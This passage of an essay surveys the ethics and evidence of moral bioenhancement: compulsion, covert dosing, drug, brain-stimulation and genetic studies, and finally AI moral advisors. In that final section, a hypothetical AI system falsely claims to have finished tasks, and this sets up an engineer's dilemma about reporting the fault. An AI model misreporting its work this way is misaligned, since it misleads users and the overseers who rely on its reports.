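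Schooling does change motives, so it is the better comparison. Sparrow, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argues that schooling and moral enhancement still treat a person differently. A teacher who tells a girl not to bully must be ready to give reasons that the girl should accept, and the girl may have an answer that changes the teacher's mind. A doctor who gives her a drug needs only to know whether it works. Sparrow thinks the lesson is compatible with her freedom and the drug reduces it, even if they have the same effect on her brain.

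This describes teaching at its best, but parents also shape small children by praise, punishment and example, long before the children can follow an argument. Doctors, too, can give reasons. If an adult with a violent temper discusses a drug with his doctor and decides to take it, nobody has treated him as an object. Sparrow accepts that people who medicate themselves may increase their autonomy. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Reply to Commentaries*, say that this is most plausible when a person autonomously chooses the treatment and it weakens a desire that was restricting his autonomy. The man with the temper may meet both conditions, but someone compelled to take the same drug does not meet the first.

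The more important difference between schooling and moral drugs is what a government can compel. It can make a boy attend a lesson on honesty, but he may leave unconvinced, as many do. A compulsory moral drug, if it worked, would change his motives even if he saw no reason to change them. Compulsory schooling also usually ends before or soon after a person becomes an adult, while a drug might have to continue for life. The comparison therefore gives some support to offering moral drugs as widely as schooling, but very little to forcing adults to take them.

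### Rakić on what compulsion destroys

Vojin Rakić, a philosopher in Belgrade, objects more broadly. He accepts that humanity may need moral bioenhancement to survive, but Gibson reports that he regards compulsory enhancement as itself a form of ultimate harm. He thinks freedom is essential to being human, so a state that imposed moral enhancement to preserve the species would destroy something that makes it worth preserving. Rakić describes putting survival ahead of freedom as a bias towards survival at any cost.

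The loss of freedom from compulsory moral enhancement cannot be ultimate harm in Persson and Savulescu's sense, which requires that worthwhile life become impossible forever. People who had to take a moral drug could still fall in love, raise children and write music, and most parents would presumably rather their children lived in such a world than died. Rakić is more convincing when he denies that survival outweighs everything else. A very small reduction in the risk of extinction might not justify a permanent loss of freedom for everyone, especially if the drug left people with no wish to regain it.

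Persson and Savulescu replied that people have never had unlimited free will. Biology and upbringing already influence every choice, they argued, and a moral drug would be one more influence. They added that some limits nobody chose are useful, such as disgust at eating faeces or reluctance to hurt people. Rakić answered in 2017 that free will has a threshold and is not a matter of degree. He thinks compulsory enhancement would push people below that threshold.

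The law treats responsibility both as a matter of degree and as a threshold. A judge may reduce a sentence because a defendant was under great pressure, but must also decide whether he was responsible at all. Even if Rakić is right about the threshold, he still needs to show that compulsory enhancement would take people across it. If a drug made a selfish man slightly more sympathetic, he would still deliberate, change his mind and sometimes behave badly. It is hard to see why the drug would remove his free will entirely when a natural increase in sympathy would not.

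Rakić may be concerned less with the drug than with the experience of living under compulsion, since he writes that people would lose their "(experience of) free will". A woman who knows that the state has adjusted her motives may wonder whether her generosity is really hers. Awkwardly for this argument, she would have no such doubts if the state had enhanced her secretly.

Rakić would keep moral education compulsory and have governments encourage moral bioenhancement without forcing anyone to accept it. Rakić and Ćirković hope that voluntary enhancement will eventually produce people who always act on their moral beliefs, whom they call morally enhanced post-persons. Agar fears that such beings might sacrifice ordinary humans. Rakić and Ćirković reply that truly moral beings would feel a duty not to harm the people who made their existence possible. This is reassuring only if the post-persons'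 moral beliefs are correct, so they also require post-persons to have a superior understanding of moral issues, which a drug that affected only motivation would not provide.

### Who would volunteer?

Surveys offer little reason to expect that many people would join voluntary programmes. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people which abilities they would be willing to improve with a drug. They were much more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as kindness and empathy, than traits such as memory. People who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more inclined to allow it by law, but no more inclined to take it themselves. The reluctance to change fundamental traits disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the drug as helping people to be who they really are.

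People may also feel little need for moral improvement. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various personality traits. They were less interested in becoming more honest, compassionate or fair than in changes such as becoming less anxious or more productive. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for how people rated themselves on each trait. Friends and relatives had similar priorities for them.

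These studies asked about imaginary drugs or about change in general, and people may answer differently when a real treatment exists and their friends are taking it. But the results suggest that a moral drug would be less popular than a memory drug, even without considering what the most dangerous people would do.

Governments could reward people who volunteer, and Rakić has suggested incentives such as lower taxes. Payment has the advantage of appealing to selfish people, who might become more willing to support a carbon tax after taking the drug, but it would not appeal to someone who plans to die in an attack. A reward can also become a threat. A student who turns down a small tax credit loses very little, but a mother who must take the drug to keep her housing benefit has no reasonable alternative. Requiring the drug for a particular post, such as running a company that builds powerful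 AI, is easier to defend, because anyone who refuses can do another job.

### Children

Young children can neither volunteer for moral enhancement nor refuse it. Persson and Savulescu think that some children should receive moral bioenhancement, if it becomes available, because character is easier to influence while it is developing. They argue that this would restrict children's freedom no more than moral education does, since children do not consent to that either. They also think that enhanced children would be unlikely to regret it later, because some of them might otherwise have become criminals.

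The point about regret is weak, because a treatment that changes what people value also changes what they will regret. Children given a drug to make them obedient might also be grateful for it. A better test is whether the treatment serves the child's own interests. A boy who attacks other children so often that no school will take him might have a much better life if a safe drug reduced his aggression. An ordinary child who is sometimes selfish would gain much less, and the main purpose of enhancing her would be to protect other people.

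In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) asked 293 Americans to imagine a 13-year-old bully whose school offered a programme to increase his empathy. Some read that he would take a daily pill for four weeks, and others read that he would play a video game. Some imagined being the bully's parent, and others the victim's. People were considerably more troubled by the pill, and most opposed it, although many were open to the game. Both had the same purpose, so the method mattered to them.

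A government that enhanced every child would eventually reach almost the whole population without forcing enhancement on any adult. This would take a lifetime, and the government would have to overrule many parents.

### Crutchfield's case for secrecy

In 2019 the American ethicist Parker Crutchfield argued in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, people should receive it without knowing. He reasoned that because the purpose of compulsion is to protect the whole population from a terrible harm, compulsory enhancement is a matter of public health, and the values of public health ethics should govern it. He argued that a secret programme would serve liberty, utility, equality and autonomy better than an open one.

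A comparison of two governments illustrates the reasoning. The first announces that everyone must take a moral drug. Some people hide or resist, so officials have to fine them or hold them down, and others take the drug but feel that their characters are no longer their own. The second government secretly puts the drug in the water. The drug reaches everyone equally, nobody is punished, and people pursue their plans without feeling that anyone has interfered. In August 2020 Crutchfield applied the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic in *The Conversation*, suggesting that moral enhancement might make people more willing to wear masks and keep their distance, and that the water supply was one possible way to deliver it.

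The first objection is that people have not consented. The second government punishes nobody only because its secrecy gives nobody a chance to refuse. People who know about an open programme can at least protest, go to court or leave the country. Harris's man with the cancelled passport is wronged even though he never notices, and so are people whose water contains a moral drug. They would wrongly believe that they were in charge of their own lives.

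Secrecy also removes accountability. Voters cannot judge a programme they do not know exists, and neither journalists nor courts can examine it. Sparrow warns that authoritarian governments could use any reliable way of altering motives to make people docile, and thinks this would probably be easier than making them act for the right reasons. If the programme were secret, the public could not tell which of the two a government was doing. The officials in charge would also escape the usual checks on their own moral faults.

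Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to notice and avoid. When doctors prescribe a new drug, a patient who becomes depressed can ask whether the drug is responsible, and her doctor can report a possible side effect. If she does not know she is taking a drug, both of them will look for another cause. She also cannot avoid the drug while she is pregnant or taking medicine that reacts badly with it. Thousands of engineers, chemists and officials would have to keep the secret. If one of them revealed it, people might stop trusting tap water and vaccines, which would damage public health for years.

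Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement is compulsory, it should be covert, which does not by itself recommend treating anyone in secret. Anyone who finds secret enhancement unacceptable can accept the argument and conclude that compulsory enhancement is unacceptable too. They can also reject the step that treats compulsory enhancement as a matter of public health. Public health officials normally deal with diseases and injuries, which people widely agree about, but people disagree deeply about which motives need correcting.

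A more recent application shows that disagreement plainly. In *Beneficial Bloodsucking*, Crutchfield and Blake Hereth (2025) discuss alpha-gal syndrome, a red meat allergy that lone star tick bites can cause. They argue that if eating meat is wrong, the allergy is a moral enhancement whenever it motivates people to stop. They hold that people have a strong obligation to do anything that prevents the world from becoming significantly worse, violates nobody's rights and promotes virtuous action or character. They claim that spreading the allergy meets all three conditions, and that people should therefore promote it, perhaps by editing ticks' genes so that more of them carry it.

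The claim about rights is very hard to accept. Releasing ticks to make people ill seems a clear violation of their right to control their own bodies, whatever they eat. The paper also describes the allergy as nonfatal, but in November 2025 researchers at the University of Virginia reported that a New Jersey man had died from it after eating a hamburger. The allergy would not improve anyone's motives either. A man who gives up beef because it makes him ill cares no more about cows than before, so he would not be morally enhanced under Persson and Savulescu's definition.

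The argument assumes that eating meat is wrong, which most people do not believe. A campaigner who agrees with the assumption can write books, make films and propose laws, and other people can answer her. If she released the ticks instead, she would impose her view on people who had never heard her reasons.

### Freedom of thought in law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 countries have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may limit how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but the UN committee that interprets the treaty says they may not limit freedom of thought itself. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, reported that this freedom includes protection against impermissible alteration of one's thoughts.

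A government might reply that a drug to strengthen sympathy changes a feeling and leaves thoughts alone. No court has settled the question. Many countries already let doctors give some patients antipsychotic drugs without their consent, and these drugs change what the patients think. But the laws that allow this usually require a serious illness and a danger to the patient or others, and they provide for review of each case. A law covering the whole population could not meet those conditions.

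In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it warns against using neurotechnology on children for purposes other than treatment. The recommendation is not legally binding. It mainly covers devices and procedures that measure or alter the nervous system, so it applies more directly to brain stimulation than to a drug added to the water supply.

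The covenant is a greater obstacle to compulsion because it forbids governments to suspend freedom of thought, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It lets them suspend some other rights in such an emergency, and Persson and Savulescu base their case for compulsion on that kind of emergency.

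## Do drugs, brain stimulation or genes make people morally better?

People who argue about compulsory moral enhancement assume that some treatment is worth requiring. Several existing treatments change how people behave in experiments, and the American researcher Paul Zak has called the hormone oxytocin "the moral molecule". But many of the early effects were smaller or absent in larger studies, and few researchers have tested whether any treatment changes what people do outside a laboratory.

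### What a successful enhancer would have to do

Suppose a company claims that its pill makes people more altruistic. To test this properly, researchers would give the pill to 1,000 adults chosen at random and a placebo to 1,000 others, without telling anyone who had which. They would measure real conduct, such as how much the participants gave to strangers or whether they reported a dangerous fault at work, because sharing ten pounds of a researcher's money in an experiment takes little altruism. They would also follow the participants for several years, because a brief increase in kindness would not help with long-term problems such as climate change.

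It would also matter who benefited. A drug that made soldiers more loyal to one another and harsher to their prisoners would look like a success if researchers asked only their fellow soldiers. Finally, a drug should not worsen people's judgement in other situations. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, point out that a person with more empathy might empathise with an abuser and fail to deal with the abuse.

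No treatment has met this standard. Researchers have tested most candidates on healthy volunteers, within hours of a single dose, using games and questionnaires.

### Oxytocin

Oxytocin plays a part in childbirth, breastfeeding and the attachment of animals to their young. This led scientists to suspect that it might also help strangers cooperate. Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo and had them play a game for money. An investor and an anonymous trustee each began with 12 units. The investor could send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, the experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the trustee could return any amount of what he then held. An investor who sent everything could finish with anywhere from 0 to 48 units.

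The 29 investors who had taken oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average, and the 29 who had taken the placebo sent 8.1. Oxytocin made no difference in a second experiment, where chance rather than a person determined the return, so it had not simply made the students more willing to gamble. But the evidence was thin. Kosfeld and colleagues used a one-sided statistical test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and got a p-value of 0.029. The more usual two-sided test would have given about 0.058, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

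Even if the effect was real, it was an odd sort of moral improvement. Trustees who took oxytocin returned no more money than those who took the placebo, so the spray would only have made people easier to cheat. Kosfeld and colleagues warned that selfish people might exploit this.

Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a review of the field, reports six failures by 2015. Another team found in 2010 that oxytocin made volunteers more likely to leave a private document in an open envelope, but then twice failed to reproduce the finding, according to Discover Magazine's *More doubts over the oxytocin and trust theory*. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Carolyn Declerck, Ernst Fehr (the senior author of the 2005 paper) and others describe an experiment on 677 men in Germany and Belgium. They had published their hypotheses in advance, and concluded in 2020 that nobody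 could still endorse the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust.

The dispute is now about whether oxytocin makes some people more trusting. In August 2026 Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, reported on 359 men who had scored low on a questionnaire about trust in others. Those who took oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger. Adding 219 similar men from an earlier study raised the figure to 16.9 per cent, but the hypothesis probably came from those men's results, in which case they cannot also serve as a fresh test of it. By contrast, Kroll and colleagues, in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, tested 211 people and combined the results with those of 321 from the Declerck study. They found that any overall effect was too small to interest most laboratories, and they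 saw no sign that it depended on how trusting people were to begin with.

The new study is the larger test of men with little trust, so a selective effect is quite possible, but nobody knows what would cause it. Fehr suggests in the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* that the hormone may lead people to expect more cooperation or make them less afraid of being cheated. The first explanation fits badly with the 2005 experiment, in which investors on oxytocin expected no more money back than the others. Which explanation is right also matters in practice, because in the assurance game between two AI developers, a spray that made Alder more confident that Birch would slow down, whatever Birch was planning, would mislead Alder.

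Oxytocin also has uneven effects on generosity. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity* (Dolan, 2026) reports a placebo-controlled experiment in which the hormone made men with difficult childhoods more generous but cut generosity by about half in men with fewer bad early experiences. Both groups may well be large, since more than half of adults worldwide report at least one such experience, according to *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*. A government that gave everyone an oxytocin spray could therefore make millions of people less generous.

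Some evidence suggests that oxytocin also strengthens favouritism towards one's own group. A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* found that it increased trust in members of a person's own group but not in outsiders. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* mentions studies in which the hormone increased cooperation within a group and defensive aggression towards a competing one. Given the history of the trust experiments, these results also need large replications. If they hold up, oxytocin would reinforce one of the faults that Persson and Savulescu want to correct.

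### Citalopram and propranolol

In 2010 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an SSRI antidepressant that increases the amount of serotonin available in the brain. They became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, at least in the most emotionally vivid cases, and less likely to reject unfair offers of money. Whether either change is an improvement depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian might think the first a mistake, and the second may be a loss because people who reject unfair offers are often giving up money to punish greed.

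A later experiment by Crockett's group avoided some of this ambiguity by using real electric shocks. People on a placebo would pay about 44p per shock to spare a stranger and 35p to spare themselves. On citalopram, they would pay 73p and 60p. The drug made people more averse to harming others, but it raised their aversion to being hurt by almost the same proportion, so they may just have found shocks more unpleasant to think about.

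Propranolol is a heart drug that also dampens the bodily signs of fear. In 2012, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues, including Savulescu, gave 36 white volunteers either propranolol or a placebo. The volunteers then took a test of how much faster people associate pleasant words with white faces than with black faces. Only the placebo group showed the usual bias, though both groups gave similar answers when asked directly about their racial attitudes.

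This seems to be only weak support for Douglas's idea that a drug could weaken racial aversion without going through a person's beliefs, because the study had just 36 participants. The test is also a poor guide to conduct, so a manager on propranolol might score better and still turn down the same applicants. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change such automatic associations and found little sign that changing them changed behaviour.

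### Sertraline and violent crime

*Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of an SSRI's effect on real violence. The researchers recruited 630 men in New South Wales, Australia, who had at least two convictions for violence and scored high for impulsiveness. Their hypothesis was that low serotonin activity contributes to impulsive aggression. All the men took sertraline for four weeks, and then a randomly chosen half were switched to a placebo without knowing it. The researchers tracked convictions through official records, so they had results even for men who dropped out.

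| Share of men convicted of an offence | Sertraline (319 men) | Placebo (311 men) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent offence within 12 months | 22.6% | 22.5% | 1.00 (0.75–1.34) |
| Violent offence within 24 months | 34.5% | 33.4% | 1.03 (0.83–1.28) |
| Domestic violence offence within 12 months | 19.1% | 24.8% | 0.77 (0.57–1.04) |
| Domestic violence offence within 24 months | 28.2% | 35.7% | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |

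The trial found no difference in its main measure, violent offences within 12 months. The confidence interval is wide, and includes both a fall of a quarter and a rise of a third. The fall in domestic violence over 24 months is more encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and a trial that compares many outcomes will often produce one favourable result by chance. About half of the domestic violence offences also counted as violent offences. The rest included property damage and breaches of protection orders.

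The trial found no evidence that sertraline improved self-control. Impulsiveness scores fell by about 18 points in the sertraline group and 19 in the placebo group, though fewer than half of the men were still completing the questionnaires. An earlier pilot study without a placebo had found similar improvements and tentatively attributed them to the drug. The men on sertraline did report drinking somewhat less. If the fall in domestic violence is real, it may be partly because they were sober more often, which would be good for their partners but would not show that the men cared more about them.

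Most participants stopped taking the tablets, even though they had volunteered, received small payments for attending and had nurses who telephoned them every week. After ten weeks 58 per cent of each group were still taking the tablets regularly, and after a year only about 25 per cent were. The researchers had planned for 3.8 per cent to stop. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering sertraline to such men than about the effect of the drug itself, and the effect of offering it is what matters for a voluntary programme of moral enhancement.

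The care that both groups received from nurses and psychiatrists may have reduced violence more than the drug did. It included a 24-hour telephone line and help with housing and court appearances. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared men in the placebo group with men who had left before the random allocation. After adjusting for differences between these groups, it estimated that 100 men in the placebo group committed about 19 fewer violent offences in a year than they would have outside the trial. But the men were not randomly assigned to stay or leave. Those who left had longer criminal records, and men who keep their appointments may be getting their lives in order anyway. The estimate is a reason to test this kind of support on its own.

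### ADHD medication and self-control

There is more evidence that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) reduce crime. In 2012 Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues used Swedish records of more than 25,000 people with ADHD to compare each person's time on and off medication. While taking medication, men committed 32 per cent fewer crimes and women 41 per cent fewer. In 2025 Le Zhang and colleagues published a second Swedish analysis, which covered about 148,000 people and used a design closer to that of a trial. People who started medication had only a 13 per cent lower rate of first offences, but a 25 per cent lower rate when repeat offences were included.

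Neither analysis assigned the drugs at random. A man may remember his tablets during the months when he has a job and a partner, and may commit fewer crimes in those months for the same reasons. Philip Asherson and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 200 young male prisoners with ADHD to a placebo or methylphenidate, a common ADHD drug. After eight weeks, the drug had improved neither their symptoms nor their behaviour. Prison is an unusual setting and eight weeks is short, so the Swedish findings may still hold outside prison.

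If the drugs do improve behaviour, they probably do so by improving attention and self-control. Someone who used to hit people when they provoked him may now pause and walk away. He behaves better and is more able to live by principles he may already have held, but there is no reason to think he is more altruistic or fairer. By Persson and Savulescu's narrow definition, he has not undergone moral enhancement.

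The distinction matters in practice because self-control also helps people carry out bad plans. Making a biological weapon takes months of concentration. An impulsive man who wanted to make one would probably give up or make a mistake, and a drug that improved his self-control could make him much more dangerous.

### Brain stimulation

Researchers can also alter activity in part of the brain from outside the skull, using magnetic pulses or a weak electric current between two electrodes. Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, found 48 relevant studies up to January 2016. Most of those that tried to change moral behaviour targeted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. In a typical experiment, healthy volunteers received 10 to 20 minutes of stimulation and then played a game or judged a moral dilemma.

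Some of the effects were large, but they were not consistently improvements. In one experiment, a current meant to increase activity on the right side of the prefrontal cortex made people offer about a third more money when the recipient could punish them for giving too little. When the recipient could do nothing, they gave less than before. They seem to have become more responsive to what others expected or might do to them, but not kinder. Another team reduced giving in both situations with magnetic pulses meant to dampen activity in much the same region. Dambacher and colleagues found that one arrangement of electrodes made men less aggressive and another had no effect.

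Darby and Pascual-Leone conclude that brain stimulation alters particular processes, such as the willingness to pay to punish unfairness, but can't enhance morality as a whole because morality is not a single capacity. Whether these changes improve conduct depends on the situation. They add that nobody knows exactly what a given type of stimulation does to the brain, and that journals probably publish too few experiments that find no effect.

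In 2018 Olivia Choy and colleagues gave 81 healthy adults one session of real or sham brain stimulation and asked them the next day about imaginary situations. Those who had received real stimulation said they would be less likely to commit physical or sexual assault. But the study measured what people said they would do, not whether they attacked anyone, and very few of these volunteers would have done so with or without stimulation.

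### Psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) temporarily loosen the brain's usual patterns of activity. Streicher and colleagues explain that this may help some people break harmful habits of thought and so handle complicated moral questions better. They take up the philosopher Brian Earp's proposal that a true moral bioenhancer must meet three conditions. It must be biological, it must not work by turning a single trait up or down, and it must improve the person's moral agency broadly and lastingly without being just another cognitive enhancer. Earp thinks psychedelics, used in the right way, might qualify.

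The most favourable evidence comes from a 2018 trial by Roland Griffiths and colleagues, who gave 75 volunteers either a high or a very low dose of psilocybin along with a programme of meditation and other spiritual practices. Six months later, people in the high-dose groups reported more gratitude, forgiveness and closeness to others, and people who knew them also noticed a change. However, the volunteers had chosen to join a spiritual programme, and people can tell when they have taken a high dose of psilocybin. In a smaller experiment by Thomas Pokorny and colleagues, psilocybin made people respond more strongly to the feelings of others but did not change their answers to moral dilemmas.

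Streicher and colleagues mention growing concern that psychedelics make people more suggestible and easier for unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders to abuse. One precedent is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made its own LSD and gave it to followers during initiation rites. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground. The LSD evidently did not prevent the attack, though it did not cause it. The effects of these drugs seem to depend heavily on the company in which people take them, so a careful programme would be a form of moral education aided by a drug.

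### Twins and genetic scores

Persson and Savulescu's evidence about identical twins comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, both get nothing. Björn Wallace and colleagues had more than 300 pairs of Swedish twins play it in 2007. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins is probably genetic. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If these were 0.4 and 0.2, heritability would be 2 × (0.4 − 0.2), or 40 per cent.

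Wallace and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for just over 40 per cent of the variation between people in which offers they rejected. Some people may reject a low offer out of a sense of justice, and others out of spite. For the trust game that Kosfeld used, David Cesarini and colleagues estimated the genetic share at only 10 to 20 per cent, both for trusting others and for repaying their trust.

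Heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to variation in a trait within a population, but it does not identify the genes responsible. Large studies have not found consistent links between trust and variants of genes in the oxytocin system. In 2022, Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues looked for genes associated with antisocial behaviour in about 85,000 people and found one clear association, with variants in a gene best known for its role in speech. The genetic influences on antisocial behaviour also overlapped with those on depression and insomnia. Most such traits seem to depend on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect and many with other functions.

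Geneticists can add up these effects to give each person a score. One of the strongest scores for conduct comes from a 2021 study of about 1.5 million people by Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues. It predicts externalising, a tendency towards impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour that includes ADHD and drug use. In new samples, the score explained about 10 per cent of the variation in this tendency. Scores for kindness are weaker. All common genetic variants together seem to account for less than a tenth of the variation in agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, and existing scores capture only part of that.

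Parents could use such a score to choose between embryos, as Walker proposes in his Genetic Virtue Project. Only about half of the variation in a score occurs within families. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variation in self-control, its standard deviation among siblings is √(0.10 ÷ 2), or about 0.22 population standard deviations. The highest-scoring of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 sibling standard deviations above the mean, an expected gain of 0.34 population standard deviations. An average couple's child would move from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. With a score for kindness that explained 1 per cent of the variation, the child would reach only the 54th.

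Even this is optimistic, because many couples do not have ten healthy embryos to choose from and the scores predict less well for people without European ancestry. Selection would also reduce rule-breaking in general, including good acts that break rules, such as hiding strangers from persecution.

### How far the evidence is from preventing a catastrophe

In 2017 Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine reviewed seven interventions, including oxytocin, SSRIs and brain stimulation. They concluded that moral enhancement was not feasible in the near future, because the available methods either did not make people morally better or made them worse. Their conclusion still largely holds nearly a decade later, since even the more promising results for oxytocin and ADHD drugs do not show that anyone has become more altruistic or more just.

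Kudlek proposes that philosophers assess each intervention separately against three standards: it should be coherent, feasible and effective; it should not conflict with fundamental moral values; and it should be compatible with equality and justice. This sensibly avoids arguments about an imaginary perfect pill, and for now most candidates fail the first standard. Kudlek also discusses Earp and others' more ambitious aim of improving people's ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and to feel or suppress it accordingly. That would answer many of the worries about changing single traits, but no known drug does it, and the ability sounds much like the good judgement people acquire from experience.

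A drug would have to work much better than sertraline to make a catastrophe unlikely. Suppose that the fall in domestic violence in ReINVEST was real and that sertraline would have the same effect on lone attackers, removing the wish to attack in 21 per cent of them. If all 80 dangerous people in the earlier illustration took it, the expected number of catastrophes over 50 years would fall from 4 to 3.16, and the risk of at least one from 98 per cent to 96 per cent.

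A trial also could not show directly that a drug stops such people. If one person in 100 million is dangerous, a trial with 100,000 participants would have about one chance in 1,000 of including one. Researchers would have to assume that a drug that calms men who get into fights would also stop someone who has spent years planning to kill millions.

The smaller effects that might matter in politics would be much easier to study. Researchers could give a drug or a placebo to 2,000 opponents of a carbon tax and see whether the drug led an extra one in 20 to support the tax, and whether the effect lasted a year. No trial of this kind seems to exist. Even if a drug passed such a trial, its supporters would have to persuade people to keep taking it, and three-quarters of the men in ReINVEST stopped treatment within a year.

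## Can AI systems make people morally better?

Few people may be willing to keep taking a moral drug, but hundreds of millions already use chatbots every week. Several philosophers have proposed improving people morally with an artificial moral advisor, an AI system meant to help its user reach better moral judgements. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue that even people who object to moral drugs could accept such a system, because it would not alter human biology and people could decide whether to use it.

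The proposal starts from the fact that many people mean well but lack the time or information to act on their principles. For example, a shopper who cares about how hens are treated cannot investigate every box of eggs. The Humane Eating Project in the United States already has an app that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. Such an app helps people act on a concern they already have, but it does not create that concern in others.

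### Three designs and one dilemma

Suppose Priya is an engineer at an AI company. Three days before the release of a new system, she discovers that it sometimes claims to have finished tasks that it has not. Her manager thinks the fault is harmless and asks her to leave it out of the safety report. He once saved her job, and she feels she owes him loyalty.

In the simplest design, Priya describes the situation, the system tells her to report the fault, and she only has to decide whether to obey. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, call this "exhaustive enhancement" because the system does all the moral thinking. In the most extreme form, a brain implant would carry out the system's decisions. Priya would then have even less choice than people under the God Machine, which intervenes only to prevent terrible acts.

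Lara and Deckers have five objections to this design. People disagree about which moral theory the system should follow, and its designers might make mistakes. They also argue that a computer cannot be a moral agent. Moral progress would stop if everyone deferred to a system built on today's values, as it might have stopped if people in the nineteenth century had built one on their views about slavery. Finally, they think morality itself would die out if people only obeyed the system.

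Lara and Deckers illustrate their argument about moral agency with the example of Geoff, who has always eaten mussels. On a beach, he finds some unknown animals that look like mussels and decides to cook them. If the animals spoke to him just before he put them into boiling water, he might be touched and change his mind. Lara and Deckers think a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels, because it lacks the emotional sensitivity to see that something morally important has happened. This was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. If Geoff told a present-day language model that his mussels had spoken, it would almost certainly advise him to stop cooking. The model may feel nothing for the animals, but Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that moral advice can be sound even if it does not come from a moral agent.

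Disagreement about values is a stronger objection. Researchers at MIT asked more than two million people what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid an accident, and found that the answers varied significantly between cultures. A system that gave everyone the same answers would therefore give many users answers they thought were wrong.

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor avoids this problem by applying the user's own principles. They base it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no personal interest in the outcome and is always consistent. Priya could enter her principles herself, choose a ready-made set, such as Catholic or utilitarian principles, or answer questions that let the software work out her values. The advisor would gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fitted her principles.

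One simple way to build such an advisor is to score each option against each principle, and to weight the scores by how much the user cares about that principle. With invented scores out of ten, Priya's case might look like this:

| Priya's option | Honesty | Loyalty | Total if honesty counts for 60% | Total if honesty counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault out | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
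| Warn her manager, then report it | 8 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Report it without warning him | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

If honesty has weight *w* and loyalty has weight 1 − *w*, leaving the fault out scores 10(1 − *w*), and warning her manager first scores 7 + *w*. The advisor therefore recommends leaving the fault out whenever *w* is below 3/11, or about 27 per cent. An engineer who gives honesty more weight than that gets useful advice, since she might not have thought of warning her manager first. But if she values loyalty far above honesty, the advisor recommends hiding a fault from the public, and that choice now seems to have a computer's authority behind it.

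Giubilini and Savulescu would ask moral experts to install "moral filters" that, for example, stop the advisor from recommending killing or theft. A filter against hiding safety faults would help in Priya's case. But as Galatolo and colleagues point out, deciding what to filter means taking a moral position, so the filters bring back some of the disagreement the design was supposed to avoid.

Under this design, Priya keeps her principles and makes the final decision, but the system does the reasoning that connects them. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will make users reconsider their principles, as a utilitarian might on learning that her principles require her to give away most of her income. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubts that many users will do so. He notes that Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who proposed an earlier version, accepted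 that their system might encourage deference more than "deep reflection".

Lara and Deckers want the system to ask questions, as Socrates did. If Priya said she would leave the fault out because it was harmless, the system might ask how many tests she was basing that on, or whether she would call it loyalty if a mechanic hid a fault in her brakes to protect his boss. It could explain how the main ethical theories bear on the case, warn her if she was too tired to judge well and, once she had decided, suggest how to raise the matter with her manager. Lara would add practice in imagining how other people think and feel. Priya might picture the day of a customer who relied on one of the faulty system's false claims.

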